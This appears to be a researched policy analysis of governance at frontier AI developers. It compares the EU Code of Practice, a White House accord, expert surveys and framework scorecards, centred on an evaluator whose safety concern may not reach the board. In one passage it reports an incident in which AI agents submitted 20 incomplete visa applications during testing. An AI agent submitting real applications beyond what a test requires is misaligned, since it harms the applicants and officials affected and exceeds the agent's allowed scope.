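Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has three measures. Under Measure 8.1, signatories define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in that arrangement | Closest part of the three lines model |
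| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseeing risk management | A committee of non-executive directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | The board |
| Owning the risks | Executives in charge of research or products, who pass parts of the job to the managers below them | First line |
| Supporting and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second line |
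| Giving assurance | A chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a relevant sub-committee | Third line |

Schuett proposed almost the same division of work within an AI company in 2022, when he could find no developer that had adopted the model. The biggest signatories have now agreed to a version of it, though that version gives them several ways to avoid its requirements.

The Code lets a company organise itself differently if that suits its structure. It lists internal auditors among those who should hold responsibilities, but only "if available", and accepts an "equivalent" in place of an audit department. A developer could therefore reasonably claim to follow Measure 8.1 without hiring an auditor. Smaller companies may assign oversight to a single director.

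The rule on the monitoring executive is stricter. This person may not also be responsible for research or product development. That would disqualify the Responsible Scaling Officer whom Anthropic named in 2024, because he is also its chief science officer. Anthropic signed the Code, so it would need another executive in the monitoring role or a good argument for its own arrangement. But the rule does not cover who can appoint or dismiss the executive or set their pay.

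Measure 8.2 commits signatories to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is the unusual item, and it could matter in a dispute over a cyber test. A risk officer who has it can rerun the test under harder conditions and show the research lead the new result as well as the evaluator's opinion of the first one.

### Staff challenge and retaliation

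The evaluator would probably start with Measure 8.3, under which signatories promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code gives seven examples, including that staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk and that those who assess it are independent enough to do so without bias. Employees also use the company's reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report and reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.

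Another example is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. This might be the most useful of the seven examples for directors, because it could show them, without anyone having to speak up first, that many employees share the same unspoken worry. Milliken's respondents often believed that their colleagues shared their concerns.

The seven items are only examples, however, and they are joined by "and/or", so a company can choose among them. None of them specifies who should hear a challenge or requires that person to answer it. A developer that publishes its whistleblower policy and holds an annual survey could claim to have met Measure 8.3, even if the evaluator's research lead settled the dispute as he pleased.

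The example on retaliation is more specific. It rules out dismissal, demotion, legal action, a hostile working environment and negative evaluations. Negative evaluations would matter to the evaluator because her research lead will probably write her next review. She would need only reasonable grounds to believe what she reported. But the text protects people who give information to "competent authorities", meaning public bodies such as the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It does not clearly protect an employee who writes to a director, so a company that read it literally would owe more protection to an employee who reported to the AI Office than to one who reported to its own board.

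### What the company has to tell the regulator

The Code's rules on paperwork may help the evaluator more than its rules on culture do. Every signatory has to assess the risk of cyber offence, which includes making human attackers more dangerous. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk probably leaves that out. Under Measure 4.2, signatories decide whether to release a model by judging whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and they have to include a safety margin. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) presents this measure alongside the frameworks of five developers. If two competent people read a test score in opposite ways, the uncertainty is arguably a reason for caution even if the research lead is more likely to be right.

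The company also has to write a Model Report for the AI Office. It must include:

- all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, and how the company scored them;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead.

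The research lead therefore cannot leave out the score, and someone has to explain to a regulator why the company discounted it. The evaluator could ask the research lead on the second day how he plans to word that explanation. He might find it harder to write than to say in a meeting, but if he writes it, the chief risk officer can read it before the release.

The account of the decision must cover any input from outsiders, but it need not mention that an evaluator disagreed. This rule requires the company to send the report to the AI Office, but not to its own directors. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the office may allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The office might therefore see the disputed score about three weeks after the release.

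Binding law fills some of the gaps. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It protects people who report internally as well as those who go to a regulator. It also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so the evaluator could report before the release. She would still have to argue that misreading a cyber test breaches the Act, and three months is far too long for her to wait for feedback. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so an evaluator employed in California probably could not rely on it.

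### The accord's four layers

The White House accord is much shorter. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

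The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the passages that set out the "layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Closest part of the three lines model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | First line |
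| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems | Between the second and third lines |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | None; similar to the fourth line that Arndorfer and Minto proposed for banks |
| Board committee | Oversee the control teams and auditors, receive their reports, and see that problems are fixed | The board |

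The accord calls the outside auditor and the board committee independent but not the internal team, which could therefore report to the head of research. The team also both finds weaknesses and takes charge of fixing them, so it would later have to judge its own repairs. Auditors usually keep these two jobs separate. The accord has no equivalent of the Code's monitoring executive, so a signatory could have all four layers without a chief risk officer.

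The accord goes further than the Code in other respects. Its commitment includes an internal team and an outside assessor, without the qualifiers "if available" or "as appropriate". The committee also hears directly from the teams that run the controls, whereas in Schuett's version of the three lines model the first line's information reaches directors through executives.

This part of the accord comes closest to covering the evaluator's situation. Her test is one way the company monitors a model's capabilities, so her team should be one of those that report to the committee. But the research lead would probably write the team's report. If the internal team asked whether the cyber test was working as intended, she and the research lead could both honestly say yes, because they disagree only about what the score means. The committee must ensure that the company fixes "any issues identified",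 and her dissent might count as an issue, but the accord does not specify who may identify one.

The accord contains nothing to help an employee if her lead leaves her out. The passages that The Western Journal quotes cover all four layers, but they include no commitments on individual employees, anonymous reports or retaliation. They also don't give the committee power to delay a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has.

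### The case for the accord

Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to internal controls and several layers of review. Meta is the best example of what the accord added, because it had refused to sign the EU Code. Alphabet's board opposed a 2024 shareholder proposal to add AI oversight to a committee's charter, but Google's chief executive has now promised that a committee will oversee AI. Only the board can create that committee or widen an existing one's remit, so the chief executive cannot keep the promise alone.

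Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* calls the commitment to outside assessment the most interesting part of the accord. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already rely on independent testing, on the principle that management should not be the only judge of its own controls. The analysis justifies leaving out technical detail on the grounds that the companies know things about their models that regulators do not, and that a rule prescribing every safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

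A voluntary promise can also have some legal effect. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has penalised companies for breaking published privacy promises. It could in principle treat a public commitment to independent audits the same way. But according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the AI companies' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors. He may therefore not be eager to enforce a document they signed.

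### The criticisms

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq points out that the accord creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and provides no government certification. It also does not specify what an auditor must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so one company's auditor might attack its models for a month while another's reads its policies for a week. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster".

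The newsletter AI Central is more critical, arguing that the six companies promised only what they already do. It adds that this is less than they had recently demanded in public, when Amodei called for evaluators embedded in every developer. The accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happened, the signatories would have written rules they already met, while smaller developers and makers of open models would have to pay to meet them.

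Some of this is plausible, but the premise is doubtful. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues could not name a developer with an internal audit department. The cost to small companies would also depend on how lawmakers wrote the rules. The EU Code gives them lighter duties, and Congress could do the same.

The newsletter also complains that the text uses "should" throughout, but the passages that The Western Journal quotes are firmer. The four layers begin with verbs such as "implement" and "designate", and near the end the companies say they are committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them. A better criticism is that companies face no consequence if they do not follow through.

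### Deadlines and the Super Intelligence Force

The president signed two executive orders on the same day as the accord, but neither gave it legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that one tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and the other reorganises a government website. An order in June had already set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release.

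On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to examine risks in areas including cybersecurity and the control of models. Clayton said afterwards that the group had set out a "protocol and path" for making sure the companies implement the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

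In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton says the group is considering going further by requiring developers to report harm caused by their systems. He cites a case where Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during testing. This rule would not help the evaluator, because a disagreement before a release is not yet an incident. It might make executives more careful about a model that one of their staff had warned them about, since they would have to report any attack that followed.

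The complaint that the accord had no deadline is now partly out of date. The task force met representatives of all six signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending for xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed on.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
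| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The signatories have until the end of December to form a team, which casts doubt on AI Central's claim that they all already have the four layers. The dates cover the six companies as a group, so they do not show which have the most left to do. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be ahead on the board committee, and OpenAI named its embedded assessors in November. But OpenAI's committee belongs to the Foundation, and whether it counts as a committee of the company's own board is open to interpretation.

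There is still no penalty for missing the agreed dates, and the wording is weakest for the board committee, which would have to hear a dissenting evaluator. The committee could hold a single meeting to review compliance without discussing any particular model. It is also unclear whether the minimum standards will be the same for all six companies, since the White House described them as "internal".

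The accord doesn't cover staff, but the companies are writing those standards themselves and could easily fix this. They could require every control team's report to the committee to list unresolved disagreements about a model's risks, in the words of the people who disagreed, and forbid retaliation against those people. Neither addition would need the government's permission. The committee would then learn of the evaluator's objection from her own team's report, if the report arrived before the release.

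## What experts endorse and what developers have published

AI governance specialists widely supported most of the structures in the White House accord three years before six companies signed it. Since then, outside groups have scored what developers put in writing about risk governance and how they treat whistleblowers. These measurements show which proposals are popular with specialists and which ones companies have adopted on paper. The evaluator needs to know whether a director would hear her concern, which is much harder to measure from outside.

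### What 51 experts supported in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. They defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55.4%) replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Twenty-five of the respondents worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

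Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or could answer "I don't know". They had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. The statements on a board risk committee and a chief risk officer were optional, so fewer people answered them than the one on internal audit.

| Structure | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Disagreed | Did not know | People who answered |
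| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal audit team | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% | 51 |
| Board risk committee | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 38 |

Internal audit leads only because the percentages include respondents who did not know. Without them, the committee rises to 91% and the risk officer to 88%, slightly above internal audit. Fewer than 40 people answered, so differences of this size mean little.

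Agreement averaged 85.2% across the survey's statements, so the three structures were about as popular as the rest. The researchers suspect that the statements' general wording raised agreement. Two respondents could both support "a board risk committee" while one imagined directors who approve every release and the other imagined an annual briefing.

Respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly with the list as a whole than academics did, but they rated internal audit lower, averaging 1.12 against the academics' 1.73 on a scale from -2 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, though people may well be less keen on auditors who would examine their own work.

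Of the experts surveyed, 98% agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities. But the researchers noted that it was still unclear what exactly a company should do when a test finds one.

### What the survey did not ask

None of the 50 statements was about employees raising concerns. The nearest was probably "dual control", which would require at least two people to make critical decisions about developing and deploying a model. It received 84.2% agreement. If a threshold rating counted as a critical decision, the evaluator's research lead could not settle the dispute alone. However, the second person could be his manager, who also wants the model released.

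At the end of the survey, respondents suggested 50 more practices that the list had missed. One wrote that companies should adequately protect whistleblowers. Another wanted companies to encourage internal critique and check whether they were succeeding, and a third suggested the three lines model. Nobody else rated these suggestions, so the survey does not show how many experts would have agreed with them.

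The survey also closed six months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and a year before the Right to Warn letter, the events that made employees' warnings a prominent subject. A similar survey now would almost certainly include a statement about employees reporting concerns, and opinions on the other structures may have changed too.

Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AI safety and governance for their survey, and acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. They suggest that later surveys include specialists from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Schuett was already advocating internal audit and the three lines model, and some respondents presumably knew his arguments. The survey is therefore good evidence that these proposals were mainstream within a small field in 2023, but not that they reduce risk.

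### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

At the time of the survey, the researchers found no public sign that any leading AI company had an internal audit team, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, gives a later and more detailed picture. The paper, from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, assesses the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after pledging to do so at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Besides the frontier developers, the twelve include Amazon, Microsoft, the chip designer Nvidia and the Emirati technology company G42.

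The researchers scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework scores 0% for a criterion it does not mention, 25% for sparse detail, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores. The team also published the quotations and reasoning behind each score so readers can check them.

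Overall scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median for governance was 20%. But a company that copied the best existing provision for each governance criterion would score 75% on governance, much higher than the same approach would score on any other part of risk management. The researchers suggest that AI companies could adopt good governance rules from each other today, but may still have to invent ways of measuring their risks.

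| What the framework should describe | Highest scores | The rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | Eight at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25% | Two at 10%, seven at 0% |
| People who can challenge management | G42, Nvidia and OpenAI 50%; Anthropic and Meta 25% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Risk reports to senior management and the board | Anthropic and OpenAI 75%; Amazon and G42 50% | Naver 10%; Cohere and xAI 0% among the lowest |
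| A board risk committee | Naver and OpenAI 90%; Anthropic 25% | Nine at 10% or below |
| Speak-up culture | Anthropic and G42 90%; Microsoft and xAI 75% | OpenAI 25%; most others at 10% or below |

The median score for an executive risk officer is 0% because eight of the twelve frameworks do not mention one. By contrast, Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, even though the researchers could not tell whether this officer belonged to the first or second line of defense. The score depends on how detailed the description of the post is, regardless of the officer's independence.

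Scores for internal audit were little better. Microsoft scored highest because its framework mentions the company's independent internal audit, but the researchers could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedures. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0%.

### What the scores leave out for a dissenter

Some criteria are less relevant to the evaluator's problem than their names suggest. The criterion on "escalation procedures", for example, rewards plans for responding to incidents. Nvidia scored 75% on it, partly for holding regular safety drills. A company could score well on this criterion without telling an evaluator where to take a disagreement.

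The reporting criterion covers senior management as well as the board. Amazon scored 50% for a rule that sends worrying test results to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The list includes no directors, so Amazon could meet the framework's reporting requirements without telling the board.

OpenAI's score for challenge is based on its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The leaders can also decide without the group. If the group agreed with the evaluator, she would have strong support inside the company, but the framework would still let the chief executive overrule them both.

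The companies were better at describing who decides whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their rules on approving or refusing a release, the strongest result among the decision-making criteria. An evaluator could often learn from the framework who would make the final decision on her model, but not how to raise an objection with that person.

Speak-up culture is the most relevant criterion. Anthropic scored 90%, partly for its reporting process and partly for promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. G42 also scored 90%, but SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses, so that score needs some caution. The paper counts eight companies at 10% or lower on this criterion, but it names five with higher scores, which leaves at most seven.

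A company's conduct may be better or worse than its framework. SaferAI rated only the frameworks, so a separate policy could not raise a company's score. OpenAI scored poorly on speak-up culture, although it was the only major developer to have published its whistleblowing policy when the AI Whistleblower Initiative wrote *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. xAI scored 75% on speak-up culture, but had broken another promise in its framework by releasing Grok 4 without a model card.

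xAI also changed its framework in a way that would worry an evaluator. A draft contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which came out that summer, scored above the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. An evaluator who reported that result under the final version would have had no threshold to point to.

### An index that grades whistleblowing

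The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades rest largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures. The institute also surveyed the companies, and 16 of the 35 questions were about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

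Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged them. Four indicators make up the area called governance and accountability. One covers the company's legal structure, and three cover whistleblowing:

- how much the company publishes about its reporting channels, its protections and what happens to reports;
- how well its policy compares with international good practice and the particular needs of AI safety;
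- whether employees seem able to report concerns safely, judging by leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past cases.

The indicator on reporting culture covers almost exactly what the evaluator would want to know. It is also the hardest to judge, because the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture. Outsiders might find fewer past cases at a company whose staff were too frightened to complain than at one where people spoke up.

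For the five companies that appear in both assessments, the governance results agree on the leaders but not on the others:

| Company | AI Safety Index, governance and accountability, 2026 | SaferAI, risk governance in frameworks, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | F | 16% |

xAI's framework says a good deal about reporting concerns, which raised its SaferAI score, while the index also took account of its legal structure and its record. xAI did not answer the survey either, so the reviewers had less to go on. Google DeepMind did answer it, and may have benefited from being judged on more than a framework that says little about governance.

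The index publishes one grade for the whole area, and each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators. Anthropic's B therefore combines views of its unusual legal structure with views of its whistleblowing policy. The written comments are more useful. According to the index, Meta's policy is of reasonable quality, but the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The index found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek and recommended that each company create and publicise one.

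The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and some of its indicators reflect its own priorities. For example, a company can earn credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. That indicator is outside the governance area, so it should not affect the governance grades.

The survey, the framework scores and the index also share ideas and people. SaferAI built many of the practices that were popular in the 2023 survey into its criteria, and the institute used those criteria for its own grades on safety frameworks. Two of the index's seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, had answered the survey. All three sources favour an independent risk officer, but their agreement is closer to one community's considered opinion than to three separate findings.

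### Would the 2026 frameworks score differently?

In its paper, SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The current version would probably get similar governance scores under the same method. The policy still has the officer and the reporting process that earned high scores in 2025, and the board's quarterly update on staff reports might add a few points. Anthropic would probably not gain much on internal audit, because it still relies on outside reviewers to check its compliance.

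Other companies have mostly expanded the parts of their frameworks that describe risks. Google DeepMind's updated framework covers manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute still recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and establish an independent audit, and found it unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The institute credits Meta with more detail on how it identifies risks, but asks for a way to audit whether Meta follows its framework. These comments suggest that both companies' low scores for a risk officer and internal audit would remain low. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the paper's percentages are best treated as a record of 2025.

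The more important change is in what companies promise to do after a concern reaches directors. In 2023, 92% of Schuett and colleagues' respondents agreed that a company should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. By mid-2026, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. If the evaluator's employer has done the same, a director could read her letter, agree that the model has crossed the threshold, and find that the framework no longer requires the company to pause.
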